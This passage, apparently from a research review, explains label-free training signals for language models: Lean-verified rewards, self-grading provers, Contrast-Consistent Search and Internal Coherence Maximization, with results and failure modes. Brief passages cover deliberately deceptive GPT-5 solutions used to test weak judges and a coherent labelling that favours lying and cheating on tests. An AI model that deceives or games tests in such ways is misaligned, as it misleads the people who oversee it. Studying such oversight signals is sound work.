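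The table shows the average, in percent, over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. Chen and colleagues computed the two confidence rewards from the final answer's tokens, not the whole solution.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Self-certainty | 29.8 | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| Entropy | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.2 |
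| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Gold labels | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL had the highest average of the label-free methods for all three models, close to the average from training with gold labels. For Qwen2.5-7B, however, training with gold labels gave 18.3% on AIME 2024 and JURY-RL gave 13.8%, while JURY-RL did better on general knowledge. Performance with JURY-RL also kept improving during training, whereas performance with the two confidence rewards collapsed after an early gain.

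The fallback for failed proofs made a large difference. When the team instead rewarded the majority answer in those cases, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.2% and solved none of the AIME problems. It averaged 43.2% when every solution in those cases received a reward of 0, so most of the benefit for this model came from not reinforcing unproved answers.

JURY-RL still compares answers, because it proves only one candidate and then rewards the solutions that match it. If the question asks for a prime between 20 and 30 and the most common answer is 23, Lean can confirm it, but solutions that answer 29 get a reward of 0. Proving each distinct answer separately would avoid this. JURY-RL reports no gain in accuracy from checking the two or three most common answers, but that test used MATH, where answers are normally unique.

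### Whether the formal statement matches the problem

Lean accepts only valid proofs, but it doesn't check whether a formal statement matches the original problem. One of Chen and colleagues' examples asks for the largest value of $xy(72-3x-4y)$ when $x$ and $y$ are positive and $3x+4y<72$. The answer is 1,152, at $x=8$ and $y=6$, and their system proved a correct translation of the problem into Lean. If the translation had omitted the condition that $x$ and $y$ are positive, the expression would have had no upper limit. Lean's mathematical library defines the supremum (least upper bound) of such a set of values as 0, so Lean would have accepted a proof of the wrong answer 0.

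Mismatches of this kind appear to be fairly common. When Chen and colleagues compared the Lean system's verdicts on the training problems with the answer key, only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right, and it accepted 88.0% of the right answers. A 72-billion-parameter language model acting as judge accepted 96.1% of the right answers, but only 75.9% of those it accepted were right. The team traces the Lean system's errors mainly to translation and to the model that checks the translation. In a separate test, 87.7% of that model's approvals were correct.

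A failed translation does less harm than a wrong one because it only triggers the fallback, but failures limit where the method is useful. The translator produced a valid Lean statement for 95.4% of the problems in MATH-500 but only 66.7% of those in AIME 2025, so proofs are less available on harder problems, where votes are also less reliable. Outside mathematics and parts of computer science, most tasks, such as writing a good essay, have no formal statement to prove.

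JURY-RL is label-free in the sense that it needs no answers to the training problems, but its proofs depend on models other than the one being trained. The translator, the checker and the prover each have 32 billion parameters, far more than the models under training. Early in training, they added about 200 seconds to a step that otherwise took 100, although reusing earlier verdicts later reduced the added time.

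### Models that grade their own proofs

A language model can also judge an informal proof directly, without translating it into a formal language. It can reward the reasoning itself and give full marks to two quite different proofs of the same statement.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that both writes and grades proofs. The developers first trained a verifier to identify problems in a proof. A further check, which they call meta-verification, reduced the number of nonexistent problems the verifier reported. They then rewarded the proof writer for finding and fixing faults in its own work before submitting it. As the proofs became harder to grade, they used more computation on verification to label them without further human annotation, and used these labels to improve the verifier. The model performed strongly on competition mathematics.

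This is more demanding than asking an untrained model for a verdict, as in the Countdown experiment. The extra demand is justified because following a long proof can take as much understanding as writing one. When Chen and colleagues gave their 72-billion-parameter judge the maximisation problem with the correct answer, 1,152, it tried to solve the problem again, replaced the function of two variables with a different function of one variable, and reached the wrong verdict.

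A model that grades its own work may also miss a mistake both when writing and when grading. Training would then reward the mistake, and regrading with the same model wouldn't necessarily expose it. Even a separate grader can miss hidden gaps, as the ComBench results showed. Extra computation can improve a verifier only if it uncovers errors the verifier would otherwise have missed.

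## Mutual predictability: labelling solutions by coherence

A model that judges solutions one at a time can contradict itself, for example by accepting both 7 and 15 as the answer to the marble problem. A coherence method scores a whole set of verdicts at once and searches for the set that fits together best. Each verdict labels a claim, such as "this solution is correct", as true or false, and a model can then train on these labels.

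### Contrast-Consistent Search

The forerunner of these methods, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), uses a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it reads a text. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes" and "Is 22 + 59 = 237? No". It then trains a probe, a small function that converts the activations for a statement into a probability that the statement is true. Before training, CCS computes the average activations for the "Yes" statements and for the "No" statements, and subtracts each average from its own group, so that the probe can't just detect the last word.

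If the probe gives the two statements the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, training minimises

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2,$$

averaged over all questions. The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 cost 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 cost 0.25, and calling both statements 90% likely costs 1.45.

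Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels. The method needs two mutually exclusive answers to each question. It also doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups is the true one, so Burns and colleagues reported whichever assignment was more accurate.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. However the questions are divided into two groups, for example by whether they contain an even number of letters, a probe that gives "Yes" a probability of 1 in one group and 0 in the other, and "No" the opposite, has a loss of exactly 0. The proof doesn't show that training will find such probes, but sometimes it does. When the team added "Banana" to half of a set of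 film reviews and "Shed" to the rest, many probes learned to detect the added word instead of whether the review was positive.

### The score that ICM maximises

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method of Wen and colleagues, keeps a consistency rule but adds a stronger requirement: the model must be able to infer each label from all the others. Each item $x_i$ is a problem with a candidate solution, and its label $y_i$ is True or False. A program puts the other items and their labels into a prompt as examples, and reads off the probability that a pretrained model gives to $y_i$. Mutual predictability is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over the labelled set $D$:

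$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big).$$

The sum is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises. If the examples mark sound arithmetic as true and faulty arithmetic as false, a capable model can predict the next label with confidence. Randomly assigned labels don't help it predict the next one.

Giving every item the same label also makes the labels easy to predict. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, which counts contradictions between labels. In mathematics the rule is that two solutions to one problem can't both be true if their final answers differ. The full score is

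$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D),$$

where the weight $\alpha$ starts at 50.

### Sixteen ways to label four solutions

In the marble problem, one solution gives the right answer, 7, and another gives 15 by treating identical yellow marbles as different. A second problem is to count the different arrangements of the letters A, A and B. One solution gives the right answer, 3, and the other gives 6 by treating the two As as different.

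Four solutions with two possible labels each allow 2⁴, or 16, labellings. The consistency rule excludes those that label both solutions to a problem as true. That leaves three options for each of the two problems (one solution true, the other true, or neither), so 3 × 3 = 9 labellings remain. Four label one solution to each problem as true, four label only one solution in total as true, and one labels none as true.

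The table scores five of the 16 with $\alpha = 50$. The probabilities are invented and, for simplicity, are the same for every label in a row. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.

| Marked true | Probability of each label, given the others | $\alpha\mathcal{P}$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 3 (both right) | 0.95 | −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |
| 15 and 6 (same mistake) | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
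| 7 and 6 (one right, one wrong) | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| All four | 0.97 | −6.1 | 4 | −10.1 |
| None | 0.97 | −6.1 | 0 | −6.1 |

Accepting 15 and 6 scores much better than accepting 7 and 6 because the solutions in the first pair both mistakenly treat identical things as different, and a model can learn that pattern. The correct labelling scores higher than accepting 15 and 6 in this example only because the invented probabilities make correct reasoning the easier pattern to learn.

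The labelling that accepts all four solutions also scores slightly higher than the correct one, even after the penalty. With $\alpha$ at 50, a four-point penalty has little effect, which helps explain why Wen and colleagues found many contradictions when they relied on the score alone. Their algorithm therefore repairs contradictions directly as it runs.

Repair doesn't remove the all-false labelling, which breaks no rule and has the highest score in the table. The rule can't exclude it either, because sometimes every sampled solution to a problem is wrong. ICM therefore depends on the search not ending at the all-false labelling.

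### The search

Trying every labelling is impossible for thousands of items, so ICM builds the set up gradually, using a technique called simulated annealing.

1. Choose eight items at random, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another item, which may already have a label. Unlabelled items that share a problem with labelled ones are about 100 times more likely to come up.
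3. Give it the label that the model finds more probable in view of all the other labels.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, compare the consistent ways to label the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
5. If the score $U$ has risen, accept the change. If it has fallen by an amount $d$, accept the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls from 10 towards 0.01 as the search goes on.
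6. Return to step 2.

Step 4 lets a new label overturn an old one. In an illustration by Wen and colleagues, the set already contains 5 + 5 = 8, marked true, when the search picks 5 + 5 = 10. Keeping 5 + 5 = 8 as true and marking 5 + 5 = 10 false scores −8.3, while swapping the two labels scores −0.3, so the program corrects the earlier mistake.

Step 5 matters because every new label adds a negative term to the sum, so the score often falls even when the label is right. If a new label has a probability of 0.9 and doesn't change the probabilities of the others, the score falls by 50 × 0.105, or 5.3, and at the initial temperature the program accepts the label 59% of the time. At a probability of 0.5, it accepts the label only 3% of the time. The search therefore tends to label easy cases first and use them as examples for harder ones. When a high $\alpha$ made the search reject too many labels,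 Wen and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ to 20 or 30, based on the speed of the search and not on accuracy.

The search starts with eight random labels as a compromise. With none, the model has no labelled examples to show it the task, so its labels are close to guesses. Starting with random labels on every item often traps the search in a bad solution. In a test on TruthfulQA, starting from entirely wrong labels reduced final accuracy only moderately, because the search can revisit its early labels.

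A version of the method for collections too large to fit into one prompt divides the items into several parts, fine-tunes a model on the labels of all parts but one, and uses that model to relabel the remaining part. Where labels conflict, it keeps the one with the highest confidence and changes the others to match.

### Unique answers and unique labels

ICM's assumption of a unique answer comes from its consistency rule. Suppose the question is again to name a prime between 20 and 30, and the candidates are 23, 29 and 27. The correct labels are true, true and false, but the rule forbids marking both 23 and 29 as true because they are different answers. It allows four of the eight possible labellings, and even the best of these has one wrong label. The error can spread, because a correct solution marked false then serves as an example when the model labels other items, and later as training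 data.

Mutual predictability doesn't depend on a question having only one right answer. A model that sees 23 marked true and 27 marked false can easily predict that 29 is true. Someone applying ICM to such questions could drop the rule, or replace it with one that only requires solutions with the same answer to have the same label. But they would have to know beforehand which questions have several right answers, and would lose some of the protection against labelling everything true.

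ICM needs each claim to have one correct label. "Name a prime between 20 and 30" has two right answers, but the claim "29 is a prime between 20 and 30" is true. A theorem may likewise have many valid proofs, but each proposed proof is either valid or not. Turning a question into claims about particular responses can therefore give each claim a single correct label, even when the question has several right answers. This works less well for a claim such as "this poem is good", on which competent readers may disagree.

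### Results on GSM8K

To test ICM in mathematics, Wen and colleagues sampled several solutions to each GSM8K problem and labelled 2,560 of them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which had only been pretrained, on those labels and tested it on 2,971 other solutions. Accuracy is the share of solutions that the model judges correctly, not the share of problems it can solve. The gold labels depended on both the final answer and the working, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked against GSM8K's own solutions.

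| Source of labels | Accuracy on GSM8K solutions |
|---|---|
| CCS | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, majority of ten verdicts | 75.1% |
| ICM | 77.0% |
| Gold labels | 78.1% |

Without any training or examples, the model scored 48%, about the same as guessing. The CCS figure comes from the best layer of the network and the better of the two ways to read the probe, so if anything the comparison favours CCS.

To test whether the model tolerates bad labels so well that any reasonably accurate set would do, Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted gold labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. The models did better with ICM's labels. ICM's mistakes probably fall on cases the model would get wrong anyway, whereas random mistakes also fall on cases it would get right, which makes the pattern harder to learn.

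Removing the consistency rule made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. It did much more harm on pairs of chatbot replies, where the search nearly always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability is the main reason for ICM's success and that the rule's main role is to prevent such failures.

### Simpler methods that come close

A 2026 follow-up by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues points to a different explanation. They built simple methods from parts of ICM, leaving out the direct search for mutually predictable labels. They then measured how much each method closed the gap between an untrained model and one given gold labels. The ranges cover GSM8K, TruthfulQA and the chatbot replies.

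| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

**Random labels** help because the examples still show the model what the task is and what form the answer should take. On GSM8K, they raised accuracy by about 10 points, but accuracy levelled off at around 61%, compared with 68% with gold labels.

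**Bootstrapping** uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next. The experiment began with predictions made without examples, used eight of them in each prompt to get better predictions, and then used up to 128 of those as examples. On GSM8K, bootstrapping needed at least two rounds to make much difference. Keeping only the most confident predictions added little, even though ICM's acceptance rule also favours easy cases.

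On GSM8K, fine-tuning on labels produced by enforcing consistency alone, without any example prompts, nearly matched fine-tuning on gold labels. For each problem, a program finds the solution that the model rates most likely to be correct. If the model rates that solution more likely correct than incorrect, the program marks it and every other solution with the same final answer as true, and the rest as false. The model labels 512 items, trains on them and then labels the next batch, so it also benefits from its own earlier labels.

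This procedure relies on a unique answer even more than ICM does. It resembles a vote decided by the most confident sample, and the result also applies to every solution with a different answer. If three solutions to the marble problem end in 7 and two in 15, one confident verdict determines all five labels. On the prime question, the procedure would label every answer of 29 false whenever the most confident solution gave 23. ICM comes close to gold labels on GSM8K, but a rule that assumes one answer can do nearly as well, so this result is weak evidence that mutual predictability would work as well on problems with several right answers.

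Mutual predictability may still help, because bootstrapping chooses each label given the earlier ones and so tends to raise mutual predictability without computing it. Running ICM without the one-answer rule on construction problems with a checker would distinguish between the two explanations.

#### Larger training sets

The original experiments used about 2,000 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used the full GSM8K and chatbot datasets, with about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on gold labels improved by roughly another 10 points. The label-free methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the fall, but the extra data still brought no gain.

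The team's explanation is that a small training set mainly brings out what the model can already do, while a large one with gold labels also teaches it something new, which the model's own labels can't do. They didn't run ICM at this size, so it might do better. But matching gold labels on 2,000 examples doesn't show that a label-free method can replace a large answer key.

#### A leak in TruthfulQA

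ICM also came close to gold labels on TruthfulQA (90.9% against 92.0%), but there the consistency rule uses information from the answer key. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the implementation requires two answers to the same question to have the same label if their gold labels match, and opposite labels if they don't.

One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all of which are wrong. Under the rule, these four must be either all true or all false. A model that can identify London as a capital can then reject Saint Petersburg without any information about its size. The four claims also contradict one another, which makes it implausible that they are all true. The GSM8K rule compares only the answers in the solutions, so it doesn't leak information in this way.

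#### Trouble reproducing ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues also ran the published ICM code, with settings its developers confirmed. On chatbot replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46% before the search had finished 256 items. When the task was to identify which blog post a man wrote, accuracy peaked at about 65% and then slipped to 60%. Knowing when to stop the search would require gold labels. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems.

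These attempts didn't include GSM8K. Wen and colleagues report that a member of their own team reproduced their findings with separate code and a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. So the method can work, but it seems fragile.

The method is also slow because each step recomputes the probability of every label in the set. Labelling $n$ items therefore takes at least about $n^2/2$ runs of the model, or roughly 33,000 for 256 items and 3.3 million for 2,560. With a 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end processors, 256 items took hours, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

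### A theory of coherence

Why should labels that fit together be true? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a general account. Suppose a model has to choose one answer $a_n$ to each of a list of questions. The coherence of the whole list is

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}),$$

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the answers together. Its negative is the number of bits needed to write the list down in a code based on the model's expectations, so a coherent list is one that compresses well.

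The most coherent list can differ from the list of individually most likely answers. In an example from the paper, mayonnaise on both burgers and chips has a probability of 30%, and four combinations without mayonnaise have 17.5% each. Mayonnaise is the least likely choice for a burger, at 30% compared with 35% each for mustard and anything else. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, with a coherence of −1.74 compared with −2.51 for each of the others.

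Unlike coherence, mutual predictability predicts each answer from all the others, including those that come later in the list. If mayonnaise on both had a probability of only 1% in the example, its coherence would fall to −6.6, well below the −2.0 of the other combinations. But each half would still predict the other perfectly, so its mutual predictability would be 0, the highest possible value, while the others would score −2. A set of answers can therefore get the highest score under ICM because its members predict one another, however unlikely the set is as a whole. Philosophers have raised a similar worry about circularity in the method of adjusting principles and judgements until they agree. According to Qiu and colleagues, the two scores are nearly the same when there are many loosely related questions, because a few extra examples then barely change any prediction.

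The theory also explains why bootstrapping works, since bootstrapping approximates sampling lists in proportion to their probability under the model. To find the most coherent list, Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, in which a program repeatedly picks one question and has the model answer it again given its current answers to the others.

#### What the model has to know already

Coherence can lead to the truth only if the model already leans that way. Qiu and colleagues consider a method that has $N$ gold labels and chooses the list that fits them best, minus a penalty for incoherence. They prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, its accuracy is at least

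$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2G + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad G = -2\chi(\pi^*) + \log_2 e,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the true list of answers. The fewer bits the model needs to describe the truth, the better the guarantee. If the true list takes 100 bits and $\delta$ is 5%, the guaranteed accuracy is 36% with 1,000 gold labels and 80% with 10,000. A further theorem concludes that, in the worst case, the best guarantee comes from the model whose expectations are closest to the process that produced the true answers. In practice that means a model pretrained on as much data as possible.

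ICM has no gold labels, so neither result applies to it directly. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining supplies the missing supervision. They conjecture, on heuristic grounds, that maximising coherence alone is equivalent to the method with labels when the number of unlabelled questions is right. They also note that a method with the best worst-case guarantee may not be best in typical cases, and they haven't compared it with the alternatives.

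They also state the condition on the model less formally, saying that the truth must be more coherent than an average list drawn from the model, though it need not be the most likely answer to every question. This seems necessary but not sufficient, because a search for the most coherent list will still pick a false one that scores higher than the truth, even when the truth is well above average. For example, a model that habitually treats identical objects as different could score 15 and 6 as the more coherent pair. *Three Concrete Challenges*, the study of unsupervised elicitation that warned of unnoticed failures, found that all the methods it tested lost accuracy when some other feature was more salient than truth.

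#### Experiments with coherence

Qiu and colleagues ran Gibbs sampling on sets of 100 GSM8K problems with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which wrote full solutions instead of true-or-false labels. After 40 rounds, using these solutions as examples raised the model's accuracy on 200 other problems from about 30% to between 38% and 40%. The model's developers report 44.4% under different test conditions, so the gain may be a return to the model's normal accuracy. Early runs sometimes collapsed, so the team stabilised the sampling by drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt.

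Another experiment used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to judge GPT-5's solutions to advanced mathematics problems. Some were honest attempts, and others were written after GPT-5 was asked for wrong but convincing solutions. The small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it judged each one separately. But when it judged about five solutions to related problems together, the honest ones made each other more predictable than the deceptive ones did. This suggests that coherence can expose errors that a weak judge misses in a single solution, although errors written on request may differ from those a model makes on its own.

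Coherence can also come from style. In an example chosen to be striking, the team ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling on 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones. The scientific answers gradually took on the tone of the emotional ones, until an explanation of photosynthesis included the phrase "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The team measured how similar the answers became and did not check whether they were correct. However, a shared tone can make answers easier to predict from one another whether or not they are right.

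#### What the theory assumes about uniqueness

In this theory, each question has a set of mutually exclusive responses, and a list contains exactly one of them. If the question is to name a prime between 20 and 30, the list has to contain either 23 or 29, and that answer counts as accurate only if it matches the one in the true list. True-or-false labels fit this framework better, because a claim can't have both labels.

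The theory works with the model's probabilities, so it doesn't need a program to test whether two answers are equal. If the model treats "yes" and "yeah" as interchangeable, they contribute about equally to coherence. Gibbs sampling can also run on free text. ICM's score is practical only when there are a few possible labels, because predicting every answer from all the others takes more computation.

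Even if every question has one right answer, several complete lists of labels might be almost equally coherent, and the search could settle on any of them. Qiu and colleagues expect a model's pretraining to rule out most coherent but false lists, but they leave open whether pretraining is enough to determine a single best list.

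## Coherence outside mathematics

ICM labels claims as true or false, but an essay or a chatbot's reply is neither, so Wen and colleagues use it to label comparisons. In one of their examples, a user asks for a medium-level sudoku puzzle. Response A is a short message saying that a puzzle is attached, and Response B describes the grid and begins to explain how to fill it in. Many other possible replies would be better than both, but the claim "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B" can still have a single label. ICM can therefore search for labels here just as it does for solutions to mathematics problems.

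### What a comparison takes for granted

Each pair of responses gives two claims, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The consistency rule is that they can't both be true.

Read literally, the rule allows a tie, in which both claims are false. But a search that allowed ties could end up labelling every claim false, as it can in mathematics. Requiring exactly one true claim per pair prevents this. Shrivastava and colleagues compare the model's truth scores for the two claims, then mark the higher-scoring claim true and the other false. As a result, even when two replies are equally good, one is ranked above the other.

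Forcing a choice can also correct a bias. Suppose a model tends to agree with whatever it reads, and gives "A is better" a 70% chance of being true and "B is better" a 60% chance. Both claims would count as true if judged separately, but if the model has to choose one, it chooses A because A has the higher probability.

A single label also hides disagreement between people. Wen and colleagues took their chatbot replies from Alpaca, a collection of user requests with two replies each, and used the majority of four verdicts as the gold label. If each judge independently picked the better reply 70% of the time, about a quarter of the pairs would split two against two. Among the rest, the majority would be right 89% of the time, so even a perfect model would score only 89%. This assumes that one reply really is better. If some judges want brevity and others want detail, the majority verdict only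 reflects which taste was more common among the four.

The rule doesn't exclude cycles, because it applies to one pair at a time. Three essays make three pairs, so there are eight ways to choose the winners. Six of them correspond to a ranking, and the other two are cycles, with A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. Majority verdicts can produce a cycle even when every judge has a consistent ranking, a paradox that Condorcet also described. Cycles can't arise within Alpaca, because it has only two replies per request. Where they do arise, a model that gives each response one score has to replace the cycle with some ranking, because comparing single scores can't produce a cycle.

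The rule also does not distinguish better labellings from worse ones. Wen and colleagues illustrate their score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims about cheating on a program's tests and writing correct code. The rule requires one winner per pair, which leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. One of these favours honesty and correct code, and another favours lying and cheating. Both follow a clear pattern, but the sensible one scores higher only because the model already associates the word "harmless" with honesty more than with lying.

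### Preferences between chatbot replies

Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 2,048 Alpaca comparisons, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the labels, and tested it on 933 other comparisons. Without fine-tuning or examples, the model scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

| Source of labels | Accuracy on Alpaca comparisons |
|---|---|
| CCS | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o, majority of ten verdicts | 65.2% |
| One human annotator per pair | 65.5% |
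| ICM | 68.0% |

ICM's lead over the human labels is small. With 933 test comparisons, each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, although the difference between two models tested on the same comparisons can usually be measured more precisely. The human labels were also a modest standard, since each came from one person. Training on majority verdicts like those in the test might have beaten both ICM and the single-person labels.

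The search needed the consistency rule, because without it the search nearly always gave every comparison the same label. But the rule doesn't make the search reliable. Labels chosen at random can also give each pair one winner, and when Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, their labels were no more accurate than random ones.

On Alpaca, as on GSM8K, much simpler methods came close to matching gold labels. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a single example with a random label brought the model within a point of its accuracy with gold-labelled examples. The model seems to have been able to identify helpful replies reasonably well before it saw any examples. This is encouraging for label-free work on chatbot replies, but it makes Alpaca a weak test of mutual predictability.

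### An assistant trained on its own comparisons

A method for labelling claims can also be used to train a model on open-ended tasks such as writing. The labelled comparisons are used to train a reward model that can score any response, and its scores then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Wen and colleagues tried ICM with the pretrained version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They built 5,000 comparisons around the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B" and labelled them with the version of ICM designed for large collections. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction following.

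The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. It also reached comparable scores on chat about 2.5 times as quickly.

If label-free signals depended on unique answers, we would expect the opposite pattern, with the best results in mathematics. Wen and colleagues plausibly suspect that the human labels were better on "crisp reasoning tasks", where an annotator can establish which response is right. Because the experiment compares coherence with human judgement, which may be weaker on chat, it doesn't show that coherence is more accurate on chat than on mathematics.

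#### How the assistants were scored

The scores came from a third reward model, a production-grade one for Claude 4 Opus, which rated the assistants' responses to prompts from the RewardBench benchmark. This measure is indirect, because a reward model can overrate a style, such as long or confident answers, and so inflate the score of an assistant that has learned the same style. But Anthropic's production reward models presumably learned from human judgements, which should if anything favour the assistant trained on human labels.

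RewardBench also contains pairs of responses with a known better one, so it can test the reward models directly. The Sonnet reward model trained on ICM's labels picked the better response in 79% of pairs, and the one trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. The gap was widest on two difficult sets, one of chat and one of mathematics, where most of the reward models were close to guessing but the Sonnet model trained on human labels reached 66%. The less accurate reward model still produced an assistant that scored just as well. Perhaps the extra accuracy matters little in training, or the Opus reward model failed to detect a real difference between the assistants.

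In the first version of the paper, Wen and colleagues made a stronger claim, based on a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and nearly 400,000 comparisons. They used ICM to label 6,000 of the comparisons and a reward model trained on that subset to label the rest. The resulting reward model was right on 75.0% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels, and the assistant trained with it won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the human-supervised one. Both were much weaker than the publicly released Haiku, which won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

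Together, the two versions suggest that a stronger model benefits more from good human labels. Wen and colleagues accept that ICM is limited by what the model can already do, but they expect label-free methods to work better than human labels once models are far better than people at the task.

### The wrong concept

Outside mathematics, coherent labels can go wrong in three ways. They may follow a concept other than the intended one. People may apply different standards, so that the right label depends on who is judging. Or the question may have no answer, so that neither label is right. Only the last two are failures of uniqueness, because labels can follow the wrong concept even when every item has exactly one right label.

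Wen and colleagues designed a task to show this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and that one always counted as better. The prompt asked which poem was better, without mentioning the sun. ICM's labels were no more accurate than random guessing.

Every pair had one right label, which a program could have checked by searching for a word. Labels favouring poems that mention the sun would probably be coherent too, since a capable model could spot the pattern after enough examples. But nothing leads the search to that pattern when the prompt asks about the quality of poems. The concept lacks salience, meaning that a model doesn't readily pick it up as the pattern behind a set of labels. The theory of Qiu and colleagues would predict the same result, because it requires the model's expectations to approximate the process that produced the true labels,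 and a model can't learn a stranger's private taste in pretraining. A person who hadn't heard of the preference would also fail, so the test shows a limit of any label-free method rather than a defect of ICM.

#### Concepts that are too salient

More worryingly, an unintended concept may be more salient than the intended one. Farquhar and colleagues raised this possibility in their 2023 critique of Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Besides the random words "Banana" and "Shed", they tried inserting the opinion of a character called Alice into each film review, choosing at random whether she thought the review was positive or negative. CCS and two simpler methods then predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at classifying the reviews.

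In a subtler test, the task was to identify the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism, and correct answers otherwise. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, repeated this mistake on new texts about companies while classifying other topics well.

Farquhar and colleagues are cautious about what the probes detected. In the film reviews, a probe could succeed by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice. They nevertheless predicted that later methods that add consistency conditions would have the same problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

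Wen and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to this critique. It does help against arbitrary patterns. A model would struggle to infer from examples that the label depends on whether a question has an even number of letters, so such labels would score badly. But a person's outlook is easy to infer from examples, because some of someone's opinions predict the rest well.

#### Adding distractions to mathematics problems

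Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a wider range of methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, including CCS and other probes. They didn't run ICM, but they did run bootstrapping, which uses less compute and produces labels about as accurate as ICM's.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was given a correct and an incorrect GSM8K solution side by side and had to judge whether the first was more correct. The researchers then added a distracting feature that favoured a randomly chosen solution.

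| Added feature | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with the solution's answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Stayed within 2 points |

Every problem had a unique answer, but this didn't stop a salient distraction from misleading the methods. The team's explanation is that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. But they infer this from the results and have no separate measure of salience that would have predicted the order.

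Real data already contains distracting features, and naming the intended concept in the prompt was not enough to avoid them. LIAR contains political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. Every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy when the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, and nearly every method's still did when the prompt was about whether it was factually correct. When the prompt was about whether comments on news sites were sexually explicit, the labels from all methods except bootstrapping matched toxicity at least about as well as explicitness. With LIAR, part of the difficulty may be that a small model can't tell whether many of the statements are true, which would leave political leaning as the only pattern it can find with any confidence.

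#### Training sets that are mostly right or mostly wrong

Label-free methods may also rely on a balance between true and false claims. Researchers can easily select equal numbers of correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions, but someone without an answer key wouldn't know the proportion. Canavan and colleagues therefore varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100% and tested whether a method then ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones.

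CCS subtracts averages to keep its probe from using the last word, which gave good reason to expect trouble when every solution is wrong. In that case, all the versions ending in "True" are false statements and all those ending in "False" are true ones, so the subtraction should remove the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the two words.

The results only partly supported this. CCS and a similar probe did clearly worse after training on correct solutions alone, but training on wrong solutions alone worked at least as well as training on a balanced set. Most methods worked surprisingly well with unbalanced sets. Imbalance is therefore a less serious problem than salience, at least for these mathematics solutions. Comparisons avoid imbalance because each pair supplies one true claim and one false one, however good the responses are.

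#### Two partial remedies

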